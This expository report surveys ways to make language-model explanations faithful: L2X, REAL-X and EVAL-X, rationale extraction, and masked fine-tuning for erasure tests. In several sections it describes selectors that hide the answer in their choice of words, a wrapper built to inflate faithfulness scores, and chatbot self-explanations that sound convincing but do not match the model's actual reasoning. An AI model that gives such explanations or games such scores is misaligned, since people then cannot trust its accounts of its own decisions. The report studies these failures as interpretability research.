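# Two ways to make language-model explanations faithful: training for faithfulness and asking models to explain themselves

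## What a faithful explanation is, and the two strategies for getting one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior depends on adjustable values called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. When a model turns down a job applicant or labels a review as favorable, its developers can see the input and the output, but not why the model produced that output. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why. An explanation can be a list of the words that mattered most, an edited input that would have received a different answer, or a few sentences of prose.

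Explanations can be faithful, plausible or both, and much of the trouble in the field comes from confusing the two qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. These usual definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, defines faithfulness the same way.

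Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and answers "positive". If removing "superb" changes the answer to "negative", while rewriting the remark about the plot makes no difference, then "the word 'superb' decided it" is a faithful explanation. Most readers would probably prefer the explanation "The reviewer found the plot slow but gave more weight to the acting, so the review is favorable overall." That describes the review quite well, but it is wrong about the classifier, because the remark about the plot had no effect on the answer and the classifier didn't weigh the plot against the acting.

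The same explanation can be faithful to one model and false of another. A second classifier might have learned to answer "positive" whenever a review mentions acting. It gives the same answer to the same sentence, but "superb" is now a plausible but false explanation, and the true one ("the word 'acting' decided it") sounds implausible. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a change to the input that affects one model's answer may not affect another's, so researchers have to build their test data separately for each model.

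### Why people cannot write the correct answers

Models cannot be taught faithfulness in the standard way, by training on correct examples collected from people. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to explain it correctly, they would not need the explanations. An annotator who has to say why the film review is positive can only describe how she reads it herself, and a model trained on many such descriptions learns to sound like the annotators. For the same reason, people who try to grade explanations for faithfulness end up grading plausibility.

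Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs better also doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights supposedly important words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights shows what the model based its answer on. Such a system might still be useful, but not to a judge who uses a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

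Without human labels, researchers fall back on testing behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions, whose merit they leave open:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

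The last of these underlies the erasure test, which involves removing the words an explanation identifies as important and checking whether the prediction changes. The first explains why one input is never enough to judge faithfulness. The two imaginary classifiers give the same prediction for "The plot drags but the acting is superb", so telling them apart requires a review that calls the acting wooden.

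Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in an opinion paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, that large language models strain all three assumptions. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. A large model may also still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. This last behavior complicates the erasure test but perhaps doesn't invalidate it. As Herrewijnen and colleagues note, if the prediction stays the same without the words that an explanation cites, one can take this as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

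Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation approximates what the model does and so loses information, which means a determined critic can always find inputs where the two don't match. They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks (a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering) or between regions of the input space. In keeping with this proposal, nearly all later work scores faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

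There is less agreement on what the scores should measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs from its explanations, but treats the result as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people. The two papers therefore use the same kind of measurement for faithfulness and usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate.

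### The two older approaches and the case against them

Until recently, researchers mostly either built models that are interpretable by design or applied explanation methods to finished models. The position paper *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls these the intrinsic and post-hoc paradigms and argues that neither has succeeded.

An interpretable-by-design model has a structure that serves as its explanation. A decision tree is the classic example, because anyone can follow its branches. Among neural networks, the best-known candidate is attention, a component that combines the model's internal representations of the words in a weighted sum, so that the weights appear to show which words mattered. But Madsen and colleagues argue that designers usually constrain only part of the network. In older attention-based models, a black-box layer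 processes the sentence before attention does and can mix information between positions. A high weight on the position of "acting" might then reflect information from "superb". Neural modular networks have a similar weakness. They break a question into named steps, such as finding items, filtering them and taking the largest number. People can read the sequence of steps, but each step is itself a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

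Madsen and colleagues also object that firms rarely have the expertise to build custom interpretable models. These firms can use a decision tree or an off-the-shelf pre-trained language model, and only the language model will be competitive. Even insurers and lenders mostly explain their models after the fact. This is a fair point about adoption, but it has no bearing on faithfulness, because a firm's lack of expertise does not make a decision tree less transparent.

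After-the-fact methods require no changes to the model. A typical one estimates the importance of each word by measuring how strongly the output responds to a small change in that part of the input. The objection to these methods is their track record. Madsen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose a method, others adopt it, and later work debunks it. Importance measures that are all presented as faithful disagree about the same prediction, and how faithful they are varies with the model and the task. Some theoretical results suggest that faithful importance measures of this kind may be impossible. Another method, probing, looks for linguistic properties such as parts of speech in a model's internal states, but researchers found equally high correlations with these properties in untrained networks.

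Madsen and colleagues concede that, despite the bad record of after-the-fact methods, nobody can rule out a good one in the future. Their stronger point is that nobody could recognize a good method without some guarantee that its explanations are faithful.

### Three alternatives and what each has to assume

The position paper then sets out three other directions, all of which keep the general-purpose network and change how developers train it.

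In learn-to-faithfully-explain, developers train the model so that explanations from a chosen outside method become faithful to the model. For example, the method might select "acting is superb" from the review, and training teaches the classifier to answer from such selections. The explanation method can be an existing one, because training changes the model instead.

Measurable faithfulness is a more modest goal. Developers train the model to handle inputs with missing words, which makes the erasure test trustworthy. An algorithm then searches for the explanation that scores best on that test. *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where several of the position paper's authors work, describes training in which developers hide randomly chosen words in half of the examples, anywhere from none of the words to all of them.

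In self-explanation, the model that produces an answer also explains it, without an outside method. Chatbots do this whenever a user asks them why they gave an answer.

Each of the five approaches rests on one belief about faithfulness and another about performance. Madsen and colleagues lay them out roughly as follows.

| Approach | What it assumes about faithfulness | What it assumes about performance |
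|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | Explanation is possible only for models designed for it | Such models can perform as well as black boxes |
| After the fact | Explaining a black box is possible, though perhaps very hard | Black boxes are more widely applicable |
| Learn-to-faithfully-explain | The relaxed measure of faithfulness used in training is a good enough approximation | Optimizing for faithful explanations costs no performance |
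| Measurable faithfulness | Searching for the most faithful explanation is computationally feasible | Making faithfulness measurable costs no predictive performance |
| Self-explanation | Models can learn to model and articulate their own reasoning accurately | The ability to self-explain does not harm ordinary predictions |

The third row includes the word "relaxed" because training needs an objective that it can improve in small steps. Developers therefore replace the faithfulness they care about with something easier to optimize, and the approach is only as good as that replacement. Self-explanation instead depends on an assumption about what a model can learn about itself, and no choice of objective can establish in advance whether that assumption holds.

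A model could in principle explain its own answers faithfully, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. It could draw on everything that went into the answer, which no outside observer of its text can do. But in 2024 Madsen and colleagues reported that they knew of no way to make self-explanations faithful, and that even measuring their faithfulness was very hard. They blamed the training data. Developers had trained chatbots on human ideas of what a good explanation looks like, which made the explanations convincing but gave them no particular connection to the model's workings. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives this view some experimental support. On sentiment classification, the most faithful kind of explanation differed from one model to the next, and the paper concluded that self-explanations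 should not be trusted in general.

Later attempts to train for faithfulness take the training signal from the model itself instead of from human labels. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, identify the single word that most affects a model's prediction and train the model to build its explanation around that word. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They reward reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to changed inputs. Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning the insertion exactly when it altered the decision. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning,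 in which training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to make a model's explanations and behavior consistent with each other. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms.

This avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, which applies to labels that people write, because it relies on measurements of what a model does. It still does not produce the true explanation. Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" because the explanations are only more likely to pass a test.

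Researchers disagree about whether language models have access to the processes that generate their outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that they don't, because a model produces its explanation through the same text-generating process as its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, reports experimental signs of privileged access, meaning information that a model has about itself and an outside observer lacks. An experiment should count for more than an argument from how the models work, if its measure of faithfulness is sound.

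### Sorting the field by two questions

The literature has no agreed way to classify these approaches, so this report uses its own. It sorts them by whether an outside method or the model itself writes the explanation, and by whether the approach involves training for faithfulness.

| | Nothing trained for faithfulness | Something trained for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **An outside method writes the explanation** | After-the-fact methods; interpretable-by-design models | Learn-to-faithfully-explain; measurable faithfulness |
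| **The model writes the explanation** | Elicited self-explanations | Trained self-explanations |

Interpretable-by-design models fit worst, because nobody really writes their explanations. An observer reads them off the structure. These models are in the upper left because the observer is outside the model and the faithfulness is supposed to come from the design, without any training aimed at it. Measurable faithfulness is also a slightly loose fit, because the training is there to support the test, and the search for a faithful explanation comes afterwards.

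An elicited self-explanation is one that a user obtains by prompting alone. The model has been trained to explain things well, but none of its training rewarded faithfulness. The experiments of Madsen, Chandar and Reddy belong in this category. A trained self-explanation comes from a model that developers have trained on some measure of faithfulness, as in the work of Doi, of Hase and Potts, and of Cheah.

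Of the two strategies that Madsen and colleagues could compare in 2024, learn-to-faithfully-explain trains the model for faithfulness but uses an outside method to explain it, while prompting a chatbot has the model explain itself without that training. Work on trained self-explanations combines the two and shares a difficulty with each. Its training objective may be a poor proxy for faithfulness, and the model may be unable to learn to meet that objective.

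## Training a model so that an outside explanation becomes faithful

Learn-to-faithfully-explain usually involves two neural networks. A selector reads the whole input and marks a few words. A predictor then receives the input with all the other words blanked out and produces the answer. Developers train the two networks together to predict well from few words, without labels showing which words matter. If the task is to classify the sentiment of "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the word "superb" helps the predictor more than "but" does, so training should push the selector towards marking "superb".

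The argument for calling the result faithful is that if the predictor answers "positive" after receiving only "superb", the remark about the plot cannot have affected its answer. This argument has a flaw, but understanding it requires knowing what the training rewards.

### What L2X optimizes

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a well-known version of this design that explains an already trained model. The user picks a number of words, k, and the selector looks for the k words that have the most mutual information with the model's answer, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about it.

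Computing this exactly would require the probability of each answer given every possible choice of words. Chen and colleagues train the predictor to estimate those probabilities instead, which gives them a lower bound on the mutual information (up to a constant) that training can raise. They also have to deal with the fact that a word is either marked or unmarked, whereas neural networks learn through small adjustments. During training, the selector therefore gives each word a weight that is usually close to 0 or 1. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

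$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\Big[\sum_{y} P_m(y \mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\; y\big)\Big]$$

where

- $X$ is the input, with each word represented as a list of numbers;
- $y$ is a possible answer, and $P_m(y \mid X)$ is the probability that the original model gives it;
- $V$ contains one weight per word, and depends on the selector's adjustable values $\theta$ and on random noise $\zeta$, which makes training try out different selections;
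- $\odot$ multiplies each word by its weight, which blanks out the unmarked words;
- $g_\alpha$ is the probability that the predictor, with adjustable values $\alpha$, gives to $y$;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and noise.

Suppose the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the film review, and k is 1. If the selector marks "superb" and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 from that word, the expression in the brackets is 0.9 × log 0.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about −0.36. If the selector marks "but" and the predictor can only give each label a probability of 0.5, the result is lower, about −0.69, so training favors "superb".

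Yoon and colleagues followed in 2019 with INVASE. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) treats INVASE and L2X as two versions of the same optimization problem. INVASE decides separately whether to mark each word and incurs a penalty for every word it marks, whereas L2X has the fixed limit k. INVASE also uses a third network to make training less noisy, but this doesn't change the objective of the other two.

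*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the predictor in L2X is a stand-in for the original model. If a firm keeps using the original, the marked words explain the predictor, and they explain the original only to the extent that the two models agree. The firm can avoid this problem by using the selector and predictor as its product instead.

Chen and colleagues checked L2X against the original model, using a classifier of film reviews that averaged 231 words and setting k to ten. When they blanked out everything but the ten marked words, the classifier gave the same answer on over 90% of reviews. Crowd workers who saw only those words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more than people who had read the full reviews (83.3%). For another classifier, a single marked sentence was enough to reproduce roughly 85% of the answers. These results are good, although the crowd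 workers' agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The selector also had access to the entire review when it chose the ten words.

### How the selector can give the answer away

Jethani and colleagues showed that the selector, which has access to the whole review, can predict the sentiment itself and encode the answer in its choice of words. For example, it might select the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. For "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the predictor receives "The" followed by seven blanks, and it has learned that a lone first word means "positive". For "The plot drags and the acting is wooden", it receives "plot" with blanks around it and predicts "negative". The predictor is right whenever the selector is, and each explanation is only one word long, but neither "The" nor "plot" has anything to do with the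 sentiment.

Training rewards this code. Marking "superb" scored −0.36 in the example above. With the code, the predictor can match the original model's 0.9 exactly, which raises the score to −0.33, the highest possible. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features (here, words) as labels, the best solution under a length penalty marks at most one feature. A code can also convey degrees of confidence, because there are many ways to mark a few words. An eight-word sentence allows nine selections of at most one word and 37 of at most two.

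The code doesn't have to depend on word position. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that marks a period when the answer is positive and a comma when it is negative. Chen and colleagues' predictor for ten-word explanations ignored word order because it averaged the words' representations, which would have blocked the first-word code but not the punctuation code.

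A less obvious failure can occur when one feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means doctors should look at images of the heart, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the right image and then leave troponin out of the explanation, because the choice of image already reveals it. In the film review, "but" arguably plays the same role as troponin, since it suggests that the second half of the sentence counts for more. A selector that relied on "but" to choose "superb" would mark only "superb".

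### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, is to train the predictor on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible, regardless of what the input contains. The predictor's adjustable values θ maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,r);\theta)\big]$$

and the selector's values β maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s);\theta)-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big].$$

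Here x is an input, y is its label, r is a random selection of features, s is a selection drawn from the selector, and m blanks out the features that aren't selected. The last term is a penalty of λ for each feature in s. The predictor's objective uses r rather than s, so the selector's choices don't affect its training. In random selections, "The" appears alone about as often with negative reviews as with positive ones, so the predictor learns that it is uninformative, and the selector gains nothing by choosing it.

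The same idea gives a test for other methods. Jethani and colleagues also train a separate evaluator model, EVAL-X, on random selections of features, then check how well it predicts the label from a method's explanation. If the method's own predictor does well with the marked features and EVAL-X does badly, the method's selections probably encode the label. An older test, ROAR, retrains a model on the masked inputs, but Jethani and colleagues object that the retrained model could learn this encoding.

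They compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. BASE-X is a baseline that uses the same optimization procedure as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly. None of their experiments involved language.

The cleanest of the three used synthetic data, for which the correct explanation is known. Each input consisted of eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which of two formulas produced the label from the others. REAL-X marked the eleventh number every time on all three datasets, while the other methods marked it between 24% and 62% of the time. REAL-X also found 93.5% to 98.4% of all the relevant numbers, compared with 75.6% to 86.3% for the other methods. But on one dataset, 10.7% of the numbers REAL-X marked were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, and REAL-X was slightly less accurate (70.1% against 71.3%).

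On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the hidden codes were more dramatic:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

A model that used the full images reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X reached 96.0% with a single pixel per image, and 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would give. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that marked the fewest features while staying within five points of the full model's accuracy. This put L2X at one pixel, a setting where hidden codes are at their worst and which few users would pick. But INVASE and BASE-X also lost over a third of their accuracy.

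The third experiment used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X had accuracies of at least 73% with their own predictors but only 51.7% to 54.0% with EVAL-X, which is barely better than guessing. REAL-X did better. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the marked regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

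These results are strong evidence that joint training can produce hidden codes, but weaker evidence for how good REAL-X is. EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, which gives REAL-X some advantage on it, and the radiologists were judging plausibility rather than faithfulness. However, REAL-X won on the synthetic data, which have neither problem.

The EVAL-X score also depends on what the evaluator is trained to predict. Hsia and colleagues note that the test is more about justifying the label than explaining the model. The word "acting" faithfully explains the classifier that answers "positive" whenever a review mentions acting. But that word barely helps predict the reviews' true labels, so an evaluator trained on them would give the explanation a poor score. Jethani and colleagues' definitions also allow training the evaluator on the model's answers, which is the right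 choice for anyone who wants to learn about the model.

### Extracting rationales from text

Language researchers used the two-network design before L2X and called it rationale extraction. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei and colleagues trained a generator to pick out pieces of text and an encoder to predict from them, using a training objective that favored short rationales and no examples of good ones. On a sentiment task, their system had an extraction accuracy of 96%, compared with 81% for a neural attention model and 38% for a simpler classifier based on word pairs. Extraction accuracy measures agreement with passages that people marked as relevant, so it again measures plausibility. Later work mostly made technical improvements. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) repeated the setup on 220,000 beer reviews with a selection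 mechanism that is easier to optimize, and got smaller prediction errors from the selected words.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes three criteria for rationales. A rationale should be sufficient to classify the text, compact (a few continuous fragments rather than scattered words), and comprehensive, leaving out nothing useful. To enforce comprehensiveness, Yu and colleagues added another predictor in 2019 that receives only the unselected words, and trained the selector to make it fail. This prevents the crudest codes. If the selector marks "The" and leaves "superb" behind, the additional predictor will get the answer right and the selector will be penalized.

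Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train the selector and the predictor separately, so that the selector receives no reward for passing on a code. This method is still weaker than REAL-X, because a predictor trained on a selector's finished output can learn any pattern in that output, intended or not. Jethani and colleagues' objection to ROAR also applies here.

UNIREX (Chan et al., 2022) optimizes faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy together. The plausibility part favors words that people find convincing whether or not the predictor needs them, so the method depends heavily on how faithfulness is measured. The usual measures are sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence on the rationale alone with its confidence on the full text, and comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence when the rationale is erased. Hsia and colleagues show that both are easy to inflate. They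 added a wrapper to a film-review classifier. The wrapper detects whether an input is a full review, a rationale alone or a review with the rationale removed. It passes on the classifier's answer for full reviews and outputs whatever confidence gives the best score for the other two. For randomly chosen highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, although the predictions and explanations for full reviews did not change.

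Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, but an optimizer can find a similar solution without anyone intending it, if the measure allows it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It found that, for human-annotated rationales, good sufficiency scores did not predict whether the rationales would help a classifier. The scores mainly captured how the rest of the text affected the model's predictions.

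### Codes made of sensible words

If a selector encodes its prediction by marking "The" or a comma, the explanation at least looks wrong. But a selector could also classify a review as positive, for whatever reason, and then mark the most positive words in it. In the film review, it would mark "superb" if it had predicted "positive" and "drags" if it had predicted "negative", and either explanation would look fine.

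Hsia and colleagues tested whether EVAL-X would catch this. Knowing nothing about the model except its predicted label, they marked the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With one word per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5%, far below the model's 92.5%, so it caught the problem. With ten words its accuracy was 83.7%, within the 10% drop they allowed before calling an explanation a code, and with a hundred words it was 92.4%. EVAL-X is right about these cases in a sense, because the marked words are evidence for the label, but they may not be the evidence the model used. Hsia and colleagues constructed these explanations to beat the test, so their result doesn't show how often training would produce them.

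Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide the definition that had been missing. Let $x_v=a$ mean that the words in positions v have the values a, and let $E_v=1$ mean that the selector chose exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$q(y \mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq q(y \mid x_v=a).$$

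The selector's choice of words carries information about the label that the words themselves don't. The paper's example is a review like "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector might infer from "not great" that the reviewer disliked the film, then mark "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day, because that word is more often associated with bad reviews.

This definition let Puli and colleagues prove which tests detect encoding. For example, suppose a label depends on three coins, a, b and c. If c lands heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation that marks only a when c lands heads, and only b otherwise, is encoding, because c determines which coin is marked but is never marked itself. But the two unmarked coins contain no information about the label, so a test based only on the unmarked inputs, such as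 ROAR, gives the explanation a perfect score. The comprehensiveness criterion also fails to detect this encoding.

EVAL-X does better because the explanation with the highest possible score never encodes. But this guarantee holds only when explanations can be any length, and people want short ones. If explanations may contain only one coin, the encoding explanation scores higher than one that always marks c and hides nothing. REAL-X appears to share this weakness, since its selector maximizes a similar score minus a penalty for length. In the coin example, it would leave out c once λ exceeded about 0.12. Jethani and colleagues used values of 0.05 and 0.1 on their synthetic data, which may be part of why REAL-X always found the switch.

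Puli and colleagues offer a stricter test, STRIPE-X, which ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to find encoding in a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, so the problem also occurs outside selectors trained alongside a predictor.

### Work since 2024

Some researchers now try to prevent encoding by design. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a network that selects features one step at a time, each time also outputting a prediction and a probability of stopping. If every choice depends only on features that the network has already revealed, the selection can't convey any information beyond what those features contain.

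Much of the text literature has stayed with joint training. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines rationale extraction with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Its training objective adds the usual prediction error to the penalty

$$\Big(\sum_l M_l - L\cdot p_{\text{target}}\Big)^2$$

where $M_l$ is 1 if the selector picks word l and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the text, and $p_{\text{target}}$ is the desired share of selected words. For an eight-word review and a target of 25%, the penalty is zero for two words and 4 for four words. Nothing in these two terms distinguishes "acting superb" from two words that serve as a code. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes Lei and colleagues' design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". That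 is true of the predictor taken by itself, but the selector is part of the system too.

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) trains two models separately, one to extract sentences and the other to make the prediction. The extractor learns from labels, produced by an ensemble of other models, that mark which sentences support at least one of a list of relevant variables. It isn't trained to pick sentences that help the predictor, so there is little pressure on it to encode the answer in its choice of sentences. The paper tests the predictor on the extracted sentences alone and on those sentences together with the full report. Only the first test bears on faithfulness, because a predictor that also has the full report can ignore the extracted sentences and base its answer on something else.

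### Leaving the selection to an algorithm

The selector doesn't have to be a neural network. In a method from Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), as Madsen and colleagues describe it, an explanation algorithm removes features that the prediction doesn't need, and the predictor learns to handle the sparse inputs that are left. For example, an algorithm might delete words from the film review as long as the answer stays "positive", until only "superb" is left. An ordinary classifier has probably never seen a one-word review, so its answer to "superb" might not mean much, whereas this predictor has been trained on such fragments.

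A fixed algorithm has a clear advantage over L2X because it has no adjustable values, so training cannot teach it to signal the answer through its choice of words. It could still encode the answer by Puli and colleagues' definition, which is about statistical dependence and applies to any selection procedure. If the algorithm uses the model's answer to choose which words to remove, the pattern of removals may reveal something about that answer, and a predictor trained on the results could learn to use that information.

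### What the strategy can guarantee

A predictor that receives only the marked words cannot, by construction, use the unmarked ones, except through the selector's choice. This holds for any input and rules out many unfaithful explanations, a guarantee that after-the-fact methods lack. The selector could still encode the answer in its choice of words. This has to be tested separately, and EVAL-X can miss such a code when the chosen words are sensible. Even without a code, the explanation identifies only the words the predictor used, not why the selector chose them.

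Madsen and colleagues warn that even a separately trained selector may produce unfaithful explanations for inputs unlike those it was trained on. A selector trained on film reviews might mark "cold" in a restaurant review because cold performances are bad, regardless of whether the word describes the soup or the beer. The predictor would still use only "cold", but it would interpret the word as it is used in film reviews. With L2X, the stand-in predictor might also disagree with the original model on restaurant reviews, even if the two agree on film reviews. The marked words would then no longer explain the original model.

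When texts are long, an explanation may be unlike the fragments used in training, even if the full review is typical of the training data. Keeping each word with 50% probability leaves about 115 words of a 231-word review and almost never as few as ten, so a predictor or evaluator trained this way has to extrapolate when it receives a ten-word explanation. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on their synthetic data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of eleven features, and the results were close (on one dataset, REAL-X scored 0.774 with EVAL-X and 0.798 with the separate models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The same check is impossible for a 231-word review, which has 2^231 subsets.

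## Training a model so that faithfulness can be measured

The erasure test needs no selector or second network. In an invented example, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.94 for "The plot drags but the acting is superb". Replacing "superb" with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word, lowers the probability to 0.31, while masking "plot" lowers it only to 0.90. An explanation passes the test if it ranks "superb" above "plot", because masking "superb" lowers the probability more.

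This assumes that the probability fell because the classifier lost the information in "superb". But a classifier trained only on complete reviews may give a nearly arbitrary answer for a sentence that ends in a blank, so some or all of the 0.63 could come from the unusual input. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Deleting the word doesn't solve it, because "The plot drags but the acting is" is also an odd review. Comparing the result with the effect of masking random words helps a little, but if a blank at the end of a sentence changes the classifier's output more than one near the start, the last word will look important whatever it is.

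Masked language models can also mishandle masked text, even though they learn language by filling in blanks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) give two reasons in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Developers usually hide only 12% or 15% of the words when they first train these models, while an erasure test may hide any share up to 100%. Later training on complete texts can also make a model lose its ability to handle the mask token. When every word is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label, but classifiers with ordinary training did worse.

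The older remedy is to retrain the model on masked inputs, as ROAR does. This carries the risk of hidden codes, and Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different model from the one in use. For example, a lender that wants to know why its model rejected an applicant would be testing the retrained model instead of the one that made the decision.

### Making masked text familiar

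An alternative is to mask words during the original fine-tuning, when developers adapt a general language model to a task. Half of the training examples in each batch stay complete, which preserves accuracy on ordinary text. For each example in the other half, the procedure picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and hides each word with that probability.

Varying the masking rate matters because REAL-X's fixed rate of 50% almost never leaves as few as ten words of a 231-word review visible. With a rate drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, every number of visible words from 0 to 231 is equally likely, so about 5% of the masked examples have ten visible words or fewer.

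After this training, when given "The plot drags but the acting is" followed by a blank, the classifier estimates the label from the seven visible words. The fall in probability now measures what "superb" adds to those words. This is not quite the same as how much the classifier relied on "superb" when the word was there. Because "but" suggests that praise is coming, a classifier trained on blanks might partly fill in the missing word and give "positive" a probability of, say, 0.70. "Superb" would then look less important than it did before.

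Training on random masks also doesn't guarantee that the model is familiar with the masks an explanation chooses. An explanation might hide every adjective in a review, which random masking rarely does. Madsen and colleagues therefore check the masked inputs with MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers developed for images. They run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record its internal activations. For each text masked according to an explanation, they calculate how extreme the activations are compared with that record, and combine the results into one p-value that allows for the large number of comparisons. They treat the text as unfamiliar to the model if the p-value is below 5%.

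Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. There were failures on a few datasets when every word was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the record. They also acknowledge that passing doesn't prove a model is familiar with masked text, because it only means the test found no difference.

### Scoring explanations and searching for the best one

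To score an importance method, Madsen and colleagues mask the 10% of words it ranks highest, apply the method again to the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. They recalculate because texts repeat themselves. In "superb acting in a superb film", neither "superb" may matter much until the other is gone. They then compare the model's performance with its performance under random masking:

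$$\text{ACU}=\sum_{i=0}^{I-1}\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of words masked at step $i$, $p_i$ is the model's performance when those words are chosen using the explanation, $b_i$ is its performance when they are chosen at random, and $I$ is the number of steps. ACU, the area between the two performance curves, is the average gap between them. A positive score means the words chosen using the explanation mattered more to the model than random ones.

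Because the score requires no retraining, an algorithm can search for the explanation that maximizes it. An eight-word review has only 256 possible sets of masked words, so a computer could try them all. For longer texts, Madsen and colleagues use beam search, a method from Zhou and Shah (2023). It tries masking each word, keeps the ten most damaging choices, tries adding each remaining word to those, again keeps the ten most damaging, and so on. The order in which it masks the words is the explanation. Beam search may not find the best order, and it still takes too much computation for long texts.

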